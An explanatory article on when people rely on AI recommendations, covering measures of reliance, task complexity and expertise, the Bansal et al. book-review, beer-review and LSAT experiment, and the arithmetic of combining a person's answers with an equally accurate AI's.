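# Human reliance on AI recommendations when the task is simple and the decision maker lacks expertise

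## What counts as relying on an AI recommendation, and what makes a task simple?

Researchers study reliance on AI recommendations in situations where an AI system proposes an answer to a particular case and the person making the final decision, such as a doctor planning a patient's care or a judge deciding on bail, accepts or rejects it. They ask when people follow or reject recommendations, and whether they do each at the right times. People sometimes ignore a recommendation on a task that they could do about as well alone. Two possible explanations are that the task is simple and that the person lacks expertise, but researchers use "simple", "expertise" and even "reliance" in several senses.

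In an experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), for example, crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, read customers' book reviews and clicked a button to mark each one as mostly positive or mostly negative. An AI named Marvin appeared over the button it recommended, with a confidence score below the button giving its stated probability of being correct. On one review, Marvin wrongly recommended "positive" with a confidence of 62.7%.

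The worker is a layperson but competent at this task, and needs no background in publishing or literary criticism to notice the mistake. Most adults who can read have spent years working out from someone's words whether that person liked something. In a pilot study without AI help, workers judged about 85% of book reviews correctly, and in the main experiment they took around 17 seconds per review.

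### Reliance, trust and appropriate reliance

Reliance means letting the recommendation determine or change one's decision. It is a behaviour, so an observer can in principle see it, whereas trust is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Either can occur without the other. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

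Questionnaires are only a rough guide to how much people actually rely on AI advice. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the AI agreed with its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), with self-reported reliance accounting for about 18% of the variation in agreement.

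Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting the AI when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, found that researchers apply these labels differently. Suppose a worker and the AI both mistake a negative review for a positive one, and the worker submits "positive". Ten of the experiments used an approach that would count this as over-reliance, because the final answer matches a wrong recommendation. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, who exclude such cases because the worker would have made the same mistake alone. Excluding them fits the definition of reliance better.

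"Appropriate reliance" is harder to define. A common definition is accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that the term has become overloaded, and they distinguish outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. For example, a person who is right 60% of the time may have an AI that is right 95% of the time, and be unable to tell which cases the AI gets wrong. If this person follows a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, the choice counts as over-reliance when graded by outcome, even though it was a sensible strategy given what the person knew. Most of the standard measures are outcome-graded, but whether it is reasonable to ignore advice is a question about strategy.

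Schemmer and colleagues also judge reliance over the whole series of decisions. They call it appropriate only if the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone, which is known as complementary performance.

### Measuring reliance

This example shows how the main measures differ. A person initially labels each of 50 reviews as positive or negative before seeing the AI's recommendation. The person and the AI agree on 40 reviews and disagree on 10. Each review has only one correct label, so either the person or the AI is right in each disagreement. The AI is right in six of the ten, and the person switches to its answer in three of those. The person is right in the other four, but switches to the AI's answer in one of them. The person changes none of the 40 answers that matched the AI's.

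| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that equal the AI's ÷ all cases | 44 ÷ 50 = 0.88 |
| Switch rate | changes to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40 |
| Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to a correct recommendation ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI right | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 |
| Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) | correct first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the AI wrong | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |

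RAIR and RSR come from Schemmer and colleagues, and both run from 0 to 1. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) explains that a low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. The person in the example missed half the chances to correct a mistake and gave up one correct answer in four. Taking advice still raised the score on the ten disputed reviews from four to six. But adopting the AI's answer every time would also have scored six, so the person and the AI together did not reach complementary performance.

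The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread, because two competent judges often agree without influencing each other. In the example it is 0.88, although the AI changed only four answers out of 50. If a worker is right on 85% of book reviews and an AI on 84%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will give the same answer about 74% of the time even if the worker never sees the AI's answers.

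Real data show the same gap. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people to predict a stranger's income, a defendant's reoffending or the outcome of a speed date, first alone and then with advice. Among participants with a single AI adviser, average agreement rates ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the three tasks, while switch rates ranged from only 0.33 to 0.54. These rates imply that people already agreed with the AI in roughly 70% of cases before they saw its answer.

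RAIR and RSR also need careful reading, and it is safer to read them together. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. In the group that saw recommendations without explanations, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%, meaning that participants switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of disagreements when it was right and about 28% when it was wrong. These rates are nearly equal, as one would expect of people who seldom change their minds whatever the advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switch rates suggest otherwise. The person in the worked example does discriminate, switching in 50% of disagreements when the AI is right and 25% when it is wrong.

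Easy tasks also produce few informative cases. With the accuracies in the book-review task, and again assuming unrelated mistakes, a person who judges 50 reviews would see about six in which only the AI is right and about seven in which only the person is. One or two decisions can therefore change an individual's RAIR or RSR a lot. Schemmer and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing 16 hotel reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time, but this made the advice people saw much less accurate than the underlying model, which had an accuracy of 86%.

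All the measures except the agreement rate require participants to give a first answer before they see the recommendation. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. Bansal and colleagues showed workers the recommendation alongside the review, so their data yield agreement rates but no switch rates. However, asking for a first answer can change the behaviour under study. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) cite earlier work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who used this step to reduce over-reliance.

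When the answer is a number, such as a price or a distance, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a person first guesses 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 110, the weight is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, 0.5 that they split the difference, and 1 that they adopted it in full. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. (Raees and Papangelis invert the fraction in their appendix, which would make the weight undefined for anyone who ignored the advice.) A researcher has to pick a cut-off to turn the weight into a yes-or-no judgement, and the choice is somewhat arbitrary. For this reason, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, reports its results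 on numerical estimates under several cut-offs.

### Complexity and difficulty

Task complexity is the load that a task imposes through its pieces of information, its steps and their changes, whoever performs it. The definition goes back to work in the 1980s, in particular by the organisational researcher Robert Wood. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, adapted Wood's account to experiments with AI advice. It has three parts:

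- component complexity, the number of distinct pieces of information that the person has to process;
- coordinative complexity, the number of steps that the task requires;
- dynamic complexity, the extent to which the information or the steps change while the person is at work.

Salimzadeh and colleagues illustrate the count with the task of predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The defendant's profile lists race, gender, age, number of prior offences, name of the charge, degree of the charge and days in custody. The AI's prediction is an eighth item, so component complexity is 8. The person makes an initial decision, reviews the prediction and makes a final decision, so coordinative complexity is 3. Nothing changes during the task, so dynamic complexity is 0. It would be above 0 if, for instance, people could choose whether to see the AI's prediction, because the number of steps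 would then vary.

Difficulty is a different property, which is how likely a given person or group is to get the task wrong. A task can be hard for laypeople even if it doesn't require expertise. Bansal and colleagues also gave workers questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American entrance exam that tests logical reasoning. These questions require no specialist knowledge either, yet unaided people answered only 67% correctly and needed about a minute for each. Guessing would yield 25% on the four-option LSAT questions and 50% on the reviews, so the raw percentages are not strictly comparable.

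A low complexity score also does not make a task easy. Salimzadeh and colleagues assign a component complexity of 6 to the review-sorting task of Bansal and colleagues, and scores of 4 and 6 to two tasks in which people spot fake reviews. Workers sorted book reviews with 85% accuracy, but the hotel-review participants of Schemmer and colleagues reached only 55.5% before they saw any advice, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both groups read a short text and chose between two labels. The difference lies in whether ordinary reading skill is enough to find the answer.

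The scores are rough. The scoring rules count an AI's prediction, its confidence score, an explanation and feedback on performance each as added information, so a good part of the 6 for review sorting probably comes from the AI assistance and not from the review. Salimzadeh and colleagues class scores from 5 to 9 as medium, so a 17-second judgement about a book review falls outside the "low" band. They also score the task's coordinative complexity as 50 because each worker judged 50 reviews, which reflects the length of the session more than the effort of any one decision. People who call the book-review task simple mostly mean that it is easy for the people doing it.

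Salimzadeh and colleagues surveyed 127 articles and found that more than 93% of the low-complexity tasks had low stakes and required no domain knowledge, while the highly complex tasks tended to have high stakes and require such knowledge. A comparison of reliance between a simple task in one study and a complex task in another is therefore likely to involve different stakes and different kinds of participants as well.

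### Kinds of expertise

Domain expertise is knowledge or practice in the field of the decision, such as medicine or air traffic control. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used laypeople or crowd workers rather than domain experts, so the field has mostly measured novices' reliance.

Practice at a task is narrower than expertise. The workers who sorted book reviews judged 50 in a session and learned after each one whether they had been right. This gave them some practice and some experience of Marvin's mistakes, but it didn't make them experts. A literary editor new to the task would have expertise but lack the practice and the experience of Marvin's mistakes.

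Familiarity with AI is also separate from expertise in the subject of the task. A software engineer may know a great deal about how models fail but nothing about tropical disease. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of medical advice to lay users, participants rated their experience in AI and their medical expertise on separate seven-point scales. Salimzadeh and colleagues recommend that researchers report such differences, including numeracy and knowledge of statistics, because a participant can be a novice in one respect and skilled in another.

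Perceived expertise is how competent people believe they are at the task, and it can be very inaccurate. In an experiment with 249 participants on logical reasoning questions, He and colleagues compared how well participants thought they had done with how well they did. Those who overestimated their performance tended to under-rely on the AI. They were not experts, but their overconfidence led them to reject advice that would have helped them.

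## What happened when lay workers were given an AI about as accurate as themselves?

In the earlier experiments on explained AI advice that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI was usually much better at the task than the people it advised. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so it would have been best to use the AI without them. Bansal and colleagues wanted to study people and an AI of similar accuracy, because each then has more chances to correct the other's mistakes.

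### How the experiment worked

The 1,626 workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowd-work marketplace. Each worker judged 50 book reviews, judged 50 beer reviews or answered 20 LSAT questions. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence score, and further groups also saw an explanation of the recommendation. Each group had about 100 people.

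The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the researchers trained further for each task. It gave an answer and a probability, and workers could not ask it questions. It is weak by current standards, especially at logic. It answered 65% of the LSAT questions correctly, whereas *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 98.8% of 1,037 questions from past tests. The LSAT results therefore concern advice that was much less accurate than a leading model would now give on these questions.

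To match the AI's accuracy to the workers', the researchers ran pilot studies in which 50 people per task worked alone. They then picked 50 unambiguous beer reviews and 50 unambiguous book reviews so that the AI was right on 42 of each (84%), close to the pilot workers' accuracy of 87% for beer and 85% for books. On the LSAT, the AI's accuracy was 65%, close to the pilot workers' 67%.

Workers had to pass a short test to start. For the reviews, they had to label four out of six correctly, and 84% passed both this test and later data-quality checks. For the LSAT, they had to answer both questions correctly, and only 35% passed, so the LSAT group was more select.

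The feedback after every answer let workers judge the AI's accuracy and their own, and the pay gave them a reason to try to beat the AI. Review workers earned 5 cents per correct answer, plus 50 cents if they scored above 90% or a dollar if they scored above 95%. Someone who copied all 50 recommendations would get 42 right and earn $2.10 with no bonus, while someone who got 48 right would earn $3.40.

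The LSAT task paid workers 30 cents per correct answer, plus a bonus of $1, $2 or $3 for reaching 30%, 50% or 85% accuracy. A worker who always copied the AI would miss the $3 bonus but earn the $2 one. LSAT workers therefore had a stronger financial reason to defer to the AI than workers on the reviews, which matters when comparing the tasks.

### Accuracy with the AI's help

Workers who saw only recommendations and confidence scores outperformed both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, a result known as complementary performance. On beer reviews they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Their accuracy exceeded that of people alone by about 2 percentage points on book reviews (a relative gain of 2.2%) and about 12 points on the LSAT (a relative gain of 20.1%).

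In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalyzed the data, splitting the results by whether the AI was right. They combined all the groups that received advice, with or without explanations. The table shows their figures alongside the pilot results and the share of workers who said they mostly ignored the AI.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
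| People alone, pilot | 85% | 87% | 67% |
| People alone, main experiment | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| People with the AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change from people alone when the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Change from people alone when the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |
| Said they mostly ignored the AI | 30% | 23% | 11% |

People and the AI were less closely matched in accuracy than the pilots suggested. In the main experiment, people working alone were almost 4 points more accurate than the AI on book reviews, but 2.5 points less accurate on beer reviews and almost 7 points less accurate on the LSAT. The shift on the reviews probably arose partly because the researchers measured people's accuracy before choosing the final 50 reviews.

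The advice helped overall because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. But on each of the 23 items the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse on average than people who worked alone. Even on book reviews, where the largest number of workers said they ignored the AI, its mistakes lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

The LSAT gain is the largest of the three but also the least certain. Riedl and Weidmann asked whether the results would hold for other questions of the same kind. On both kinds of review, people with the AI still did better than either people or the AI alone. On the LSAT, their estimated lead was 4.2 points, but the 95% interval ran from −2.1 to 9.9. With only 20 questions, the experiment cannot establish that people with this AI would beat the AI alone on LSAT questions in general.

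### What explanations added

Bansal and colleagues mainly wanted to test explanations. Some workers judging reviews saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. Others saw highlights for both the positive and the negative answer. In a third version, which the researchers called adaptive, workers saw highlights for the other answer only when the AI's confidence was low. Because workers in an early pilot had complained about the quality of the AI's explanations, one of the researchers also picked out convincing phrases by hand. No automatic method gave reasonable results on the LSAT, so all the explanations there were short arguments written by a person.

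None of these versions made workers significantly more accurate than the confidence score alone. On beer reviews, for instance, accuracy was 88% with the simplest highlights and 89% without them. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, so the extra correct answers and the extra mistakes roughly cancelled out. The one exception was on book reviews, where workers who saw the simplest highlights did about 5% better when the AI was wrong than those who saw only confidence scores.

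Later work supports the general pattern but also shows its limits. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 308 people, explanations from a language model increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 people answered LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on 60% of them. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, those who also saw the human-written explanations from the 2021 experiment scored 55.5%, and those who saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5%.

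People who read the ChatGPT-5 explanations accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its mistakes (47.5%, against 27.5% for people who saw only the answers). Each group had only 20 people, and the questions were unusual in that such a model got four in ten of them wrong. Still, the result suggests that explanations failed in 2021 partly because of the kind of explanation used. Highlighted words can show a worker what influenced the AI's answer without giving any reason to think the answer is right.

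### How workers said they used the AI

After the task, workers described in their own words how they had used Marvin's information. The researchers randomly selected 30 descriptions from each group that had received advice, discarded 11 poor ones and sorted the remaining 409 by overall approach. Two people sorted them and agreed on 93% of the descriptions they both read. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, gives the full counts.

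| Approach | Workers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI as a starting point | 190 (47%) | "I looked at his prediction and then I read the passage." |
| Decided first, then checked against the AI | 102 (25%) | "I ignored it until I made my decision and then verified what it said." |
| Mostly ignored the AI | 90 (22%) | "I didn't. I figured out the paragraph for myself." |
| Mostly followed the AI | 23 (6%) | "I went with Marvin most times." |

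People who mostly ignored the AI were a minority, even on book reviews, where they made up 30%. Almost three-quarters of workers said they combined the AI's answer with their own judgement in some way. The word "ignored" can easily mislead, because the worker in the second example did consult the AI before submitting an answer. These self-reports are also only a rough guide to what people did.

Some workers followed the AI on some reviews and not on others, depending on their own confidence or the AI's confidence score. Ninety mentioned the score, and 24 of them described a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%, below which they distrusted the recommendation. Another 54 said they went with the AI when they could not decide.

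Others changed their approach after getting feedback. A worker on the book reviews tried taking Marvin's advice for a few rounds but "stopped after I got 2 incorrect answers". A worker on the beer reviews began by judging alone, got several wrong and "just switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time." Both were reacting to a handful of cases, and Marvin was exactly as accurate on the books as on the beers. Everyone doing a task saw the reviews in the same order, so an early run of good or bad advice could have influenced a whole group.

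Workers' opinions of the AI did not match how much it helped them. Among those who saw only confidence scores, 57% of beer workers, 49% of book workers and 45% of LSAT workers agreed that the AI had helped them, even though the LSAT workers gained the most accuracy. The researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance or test them for significance.

### Did the simplicity of the task make people ignore the AI?

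It is tempting to read the results this way. Reviews are easier than logic questions, and two to three times as many people said that they ignored the AI on reviews as on the LSAT. But Bansal and colleagues did not vary the complexity of any task. They chose three different tasks, and the reviews and the LSAT differ in many other ways that could affect how people use advice:

- A review has two possible answers and an LSAT question has four. A worker who distrusts the AI on a review knows at once what the alternative is, but on the LSAT still has to choose among three options.
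- An LSAT question took more than three times as long as a review, so accepting a recommendation saved more work on the LSAT.
- On the LSAT, the advice sat in a separate panel instead of over the answer buttons, a layout that the researchers chose to discourage blind copying.
- The entry test, the bonuses and the number of items also differed.

The separate panel should have made the AI's advice easier to ignore on the LSAT, yet fewer LSAT workers ignored it. The panel probably explains why LSAT workers more often used the AI to check an answer they already had. The time saved and the more generous bonuses both favoured reliance on the AI for the LSAT, and the experiment cannot separate their effects from that of the questions' difficulty.

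Comparing the beer and book reviews is more informative because nearly everything else was the same. Both tasks offered two options, took about the same time per review, and had the same screen, pay and AI accuracy (84%). They were also equally complex, so complexity cannot explain why 30% of workers on book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, against 23% on beer reviews. The gap may be partly due to chance, since it comes from roughly 150 descriptions per task.

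Bansal and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much the workers' errors overlapped with the AI's. They argue that people and the AI tended to get the same book reviews wrong, so workers seldom saw the AI get one right that they would have missed. Beer reviews and the LSAT had more cases that were hard for people but not for the AI. Workers who received feedback after every answer could have noticed this and adjusted.

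*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides newer analyses that can be used to check this account. It compared the AI's answers with those of people who had worked alone, and found that they disagreed on 22% of book reviews (11 of 50) and 30% of beer reviews (15 of 50). Combined with the accuracy figures, these rates imply that on books the AI was right in about five of the 11 disagreements and the person in about six. On beer, the AI was right in about eight of the 15 and the person in about seven. A book worker who overruled Marvin was therefore right slightly more often than not, and had fewer disagreements to learn from than a beer worker.

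Error overlap is only a small part of the reason, however. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, the disagreement rates would have been about 24% on books and 29% on beer, not far from the real ones. Most of the difference between the two tasks arose because people judged the book reviews more accurately, so the AI had fewer mistakes to correct. The same reasoning fits the LSAT, where people working alone were wrong on about 42% of the questions that the AI answered correctly.

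Bansal and colleagues also suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less, but this explanation fits less well. Judging by Riedl and Weidmann's figures, people working alone correctly judged about 81% of the book reviews that the AI got wrong, compared with about 86% of the beer reviews it got wrong. The AI also made mistakes far more often on the LSAT, where the fewest workers ignored it. How the AI's record compares with the worker's own seems to be what matters. Equal accuracy limits the value of advice for arithmetical reasons.

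The same data also raise doubts about whether people made less use of good advice on the easier tasks. The gain from correct advice was much smaller on books than on the LSAT, but someone who would have been right anyway has nothing to gain. A fairer measure is the share of people's mistakes that correct advice removed. On the items that the AI got right, people working alone were wrong about 11% of the time on books, 19% on beer and 42% on the LSAT. Seeing the AI's answer removed between 57% and 59% of those mistakes in each task.

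The effect of wrong advice varied more between tasks. It led people to give about 14% fewer correct answers than they otherwise would have on books, 15% fewer on beer and 24% fewer on the LSAT. So workers on the easy tasks followed helpful advice about as readily as those on the LSAT, but were better at resisting harmful advice. A likely reason is that they could check a recommendation by reading the review, whereas checking an LSAT answer means working through the argument. These percentages are averages over whole groups, including people who saw explanations, and don't measure how often people switched their answers.

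Workers doing the same task also varied widely in how much they deferred to the AI. Riedl and Weidmann estimated how strongly each worker leaned towards the AI's answers, separately from how good the worker's own judgement was. On beer reviews and the LSAT, workers differed nearly as much in deference as in judgement. On book reviews, they differed about half as much in deference as in judgement. Everyone doing a given task saw the same items, so the task's complexity cannot explain why some workers deferred more than others. Confidence or early experience with the AI might explain it, but the experiment measured neither.

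Simplicity could still have mattered indirectly, because people do well alone on an easy task and so have less use for an AI of fixed accuracy. To separate the effect of simplicity from that of relative accuracy, a researcher would have to vary the complexity of one task and adjust the AI each time to keep its accuracy the same relative to people's. The 2021 experiment came closest to this with the two kinds of review, but people's accuracy differed between them while the complexity stayed the same.

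The experiment is even less informative about the effect of expertise, because all the participants were laypeople. Bansal and colleagues list user expertise among the factors they did not explore, and they caution that their results may not carry over to experts making high-stakes decisions, such as medical diagnoses. When their paper reports that people ignored the AI more where its "expertise" did not supplement their own, the word refers to which items the workers and the AI each got right, not to domain expertise. The workers who ignored the AI most often were laypeople who were already good at the task.

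## Is it reasonable to ignore advice that is no more accurate than you are?

On a task with two possible answers, a person who adopts an equally accurate AI's answer in every disagreement gains nothing on average. Someone who cannot tell when the AI is more likely than they are to be right therefore loses no accuracy by ignoring it. The advice becomes useful when the person can tell, for instance because they know which of their own answers are less reliable.

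### Why switching to an equally accurate AI gains nothing

Let h be the share of cases that the person gets right alone, a the share that the AI gets right, and b the share that both get right. Then:

- AI right, person wrong = a − b
- person right, AI wrong = h − b

When there are only two possible answers, either the person or the AI is right whenever they disagree. If a is the AI's accuracy, h is the person's, and b is the share of cases in which both are right, then the AI alone is right in a − b of cases and the person alone in h − b. A person who always switches to the AI's answer gains the first share and loses the second, so their accuracy changes by a − h. If the two are equally accurate, each is right in half of the disagreements, and switching leaves the person's accuracy unchanged. This holds however often they make the same mistakes, because b cancels out.

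Suppose a person and an AI are each 85% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of cases. Only the AI is right on 12.75%, and only the person is right on another 12.75%, so they disagree on 25.5% of cases. The person will be right 85% of the time whether they never switch to the AI's answer, always switch or toss a coin over each disagreement.

When a task has more than two options, such as a four-option LSAT question, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, so two equally accurate parties may each be right in fewer than half of their disagreements. Always switching to the AI's answer still changes accuracy by a − h, the AI's accuracy minus the person's.

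### How shared mistakes limit the gain

A person who chose correctly every time they and the AI disagreed would be wrong only when both were wrong. If each is 85% accurate and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of cases, so perfect choices would raise accuracy from 85% to 97.75%. Real mistakes tend to overlap, because some cases are hard for everyone. If both are wrong on 12% of cases, each is wrong alone on only 3%, and perfect choices would raise accuracy only to 88%.

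The table shows how this ceiling falls as error overlap grows, with both parties 85% accurate throughout.

| Both wrong | Only the AI right | Only the person right | Disagreements | Accuracy with perfect choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 15% | 30% | 100% |
| 2.25% (unrelated mistakes) | 12.75% | 12.75% | 25.5% | 97.75% |
| 7% | 8% | 8% | 16% | 93% |
| 12% | 3% | 3% | 6% | 88% |
| 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85% |

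*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) points out a limit on how much a person can gain by choosing perfectly between their own answer and the AI's when the two are not equally accurate. The gain over the more accurate of the two is at most the share of cases that only the AI gets right (a − b) or the share that only the person gets right (h − b), whichever is smaller.

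A person and an AI might together solve a case that each got wrong alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, treat this as a separate source of improvement from choosing the better of the two answers. In their example of 25 cases, the AI makes 13 mistakes and the person 15, including five cases that both get wrong. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would cut the AI's 13 mistakes to five. Correcting those five would take an answer that neither had proposed, such as "benign tumour" when one had said "malignant" and the other "no cancer". On a task with only two options, a person and an AI who are both wrong have given the same answer, so the person would have to reject it with no disagreement to prompt a second look.

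Hemmer and colleagues attribute differences between a person's mistakes and an AI's to the two having different information or processing the same information differently. A radiologist who has talked to the patient knows things that an AI reading only the scan does not. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured the second kind of difference by having 145 people and five image-recognition networks label the same distorted photographs. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's and a network's judgements, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. An AI can therefore give a more useful second opinion than an equally accurate person.

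### How confidence makes equally accurate advice useful

Suppose a person feels sure on 70% of cases and is right on 95% of those. On the other 30% they feel unsure and are right on 62%, so their overall accuracy is 85.1%. The table pairs this person with two AIs, each 85% accurate overall.

| | Sure (70% of cases) | Unsure (30% of cases) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 95% | 62% | 85.1% |
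| First AI, equally accurate on both kinds of case | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Person, taking the first AI's answer when unsure | 95% | 85% | 92% |
| Second AI, which also struggles when the person is unsure | 94.9% | 62% | 85% |
| Person, taking the second AI's answer when unsure | 95% | 62% | 85.1% |

With the first AI, the person gains almost 7 points while ignoring its advice on 70% of cases. If the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated within each kind of case, the person's final answers will still match the AI's about 87% of the time. With the second AI, the person gains nothing, although both AIs have the same overall accuracy.

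Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar problem in real data. When the AI had low confidence, it was right only 37.7% of the time, but unaided people were right only 28.4% of the time, so handing those cases to people would have lowered accuracy.

Confidence helps only through its effect on whether people keep their own answer or switch to the AI's. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analyze two-option tasks, assuming that people never change an answer on which they and the AI agree. They prove that people using AI can beat both the person alone and the AI alone only if people are right more often than wrong when they keep their own answer against the AI's, and the AI is right more often than wrong when they switch to its answer.

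One of their seven clinical examples comes close to matched accuracy. Orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, first alone and then with a real AI system. Alone they were right on 79% of decisions, and the AI on 78%. They disagreed in 97 of 288 decisions, with the orthopaedist right in 50 and the AI in 47, almost the even split that the arithmetic predicts. (Campagner and colleagues describe seven orthopaedists and 12 images, which would yield only 84 decisions, so the description of the study must be incomplete.)

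| What the orthopaedists did in a disagreement | Decisions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their own answer | 54 | 45 |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 43 | 38 |

The orthopaedists chose correctly in 83 of the 97 cases where they and the AI had disagreed, and their accuracy rose to 88%. It would have reached 90% if they had kept every answer that matched the AI's. They corrected 10 of the 14 answers that both had got wrong, but they also changed 16 of the 177 that both had got right.

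### When following the more confident party backfires

If the AI gives a confidence score, an obvious rule is to follow whichever of the two, the person or the AI, is more confident. Suppose the person is 70% confident in one answer and the AI is 90% confident in the other. If both are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time and so on, the AI will be right in about 79% of such cases. This assumes that the two answers are equally common and that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

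Without those extra assumptions, the rule can fail badly. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining two calibrated probabilities will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party alone, unless it essentially always defers to the same party.

A small example with 20 reviews shows how this can happen. The first ten are:

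- five reviews on which the person is 60% confident in "positive" and the AI is 70% confident in "negative", of which three are in fact positive;
- five reviews on which the person is certain of "negative" and the AI is 70% confident in "negative", all of which are in fact negative.

In the other ten reviews, the person and the AI swap roles. Both are perfectly calibrated, and each gets 15 of the 20 right. But following the more confident party gets only 14 right. The AI's 70% is an average over easy and hard reviews, and it is right only 40% of the time when the person disagrees. Someone who knew this from experience could side with the less confident party in these disagreements and get 16 right.

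Peng and colleagues conclude that people need some knowledge of how their own mistakes relate to the AI's, or good reason to think that the mistakes are unrelated. The exception is when one party decides by default and the other overrules it only when certain, and that certainty is always justified. Accuracy then cannot fall. A reader who sees that the AI has plainly misread a sarcastic review is close to this situation.

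People can also misjudge what the AI's advice adds to their own evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) consider a doctor who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already reflects the patient's test results. The doctor counts the results twice, once directly and once through the AI. In their model, this mistake can make an informative AI harmful, especially if the AI is weak and uses much of the same evidence as the doctor.

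Even so, confidence is often informative in practice. In the photograph experiment, Steyvers and colleagues used a statistical model to combine each person's answer with a network's. On the most distorted images, the combined answer was right 63.6% of the time without confidence ratings, 68.6% with the person's ratings, 70.7% with the network's and 72.2% with both.

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025), Yáñez, Luo and colleagues asked neuroscientists and language models to pick the genuine version of a research abstract from two options. The models were slightly more accurate, yet adding a neuroscientist's judgement improved every team of models. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings, teams with a person no longer did reliably better. In both studies a formula weighed the answers, so the results show how much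 the ratings could help but not how well people would use them.

### Does showing the AI's uncertainty help laypeople?

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*. In their first experiment, 445 people recruited online classified individuals from one of three datasets: census records, German credit applications or student records. Each person judged 40 cases with two possible answers and learned after each one whether they had been right. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation for each case, and a third also saw how uncertain the AI was. The AI was right on 88% of the census cases, 76% of the credit cases and 82% of the student cases.

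People who saw the AI's recommendations were much more accurate than those who worked alone (p < 0.0001), and people who also saw the AI's uncertainty were slightly more accurate still (p = 0.049). Judging by the test statistics, the second gain was about a quarter the size of the first. People's confidence in their own answers tracked their accuracy best when they saw the AI's uncertainty.

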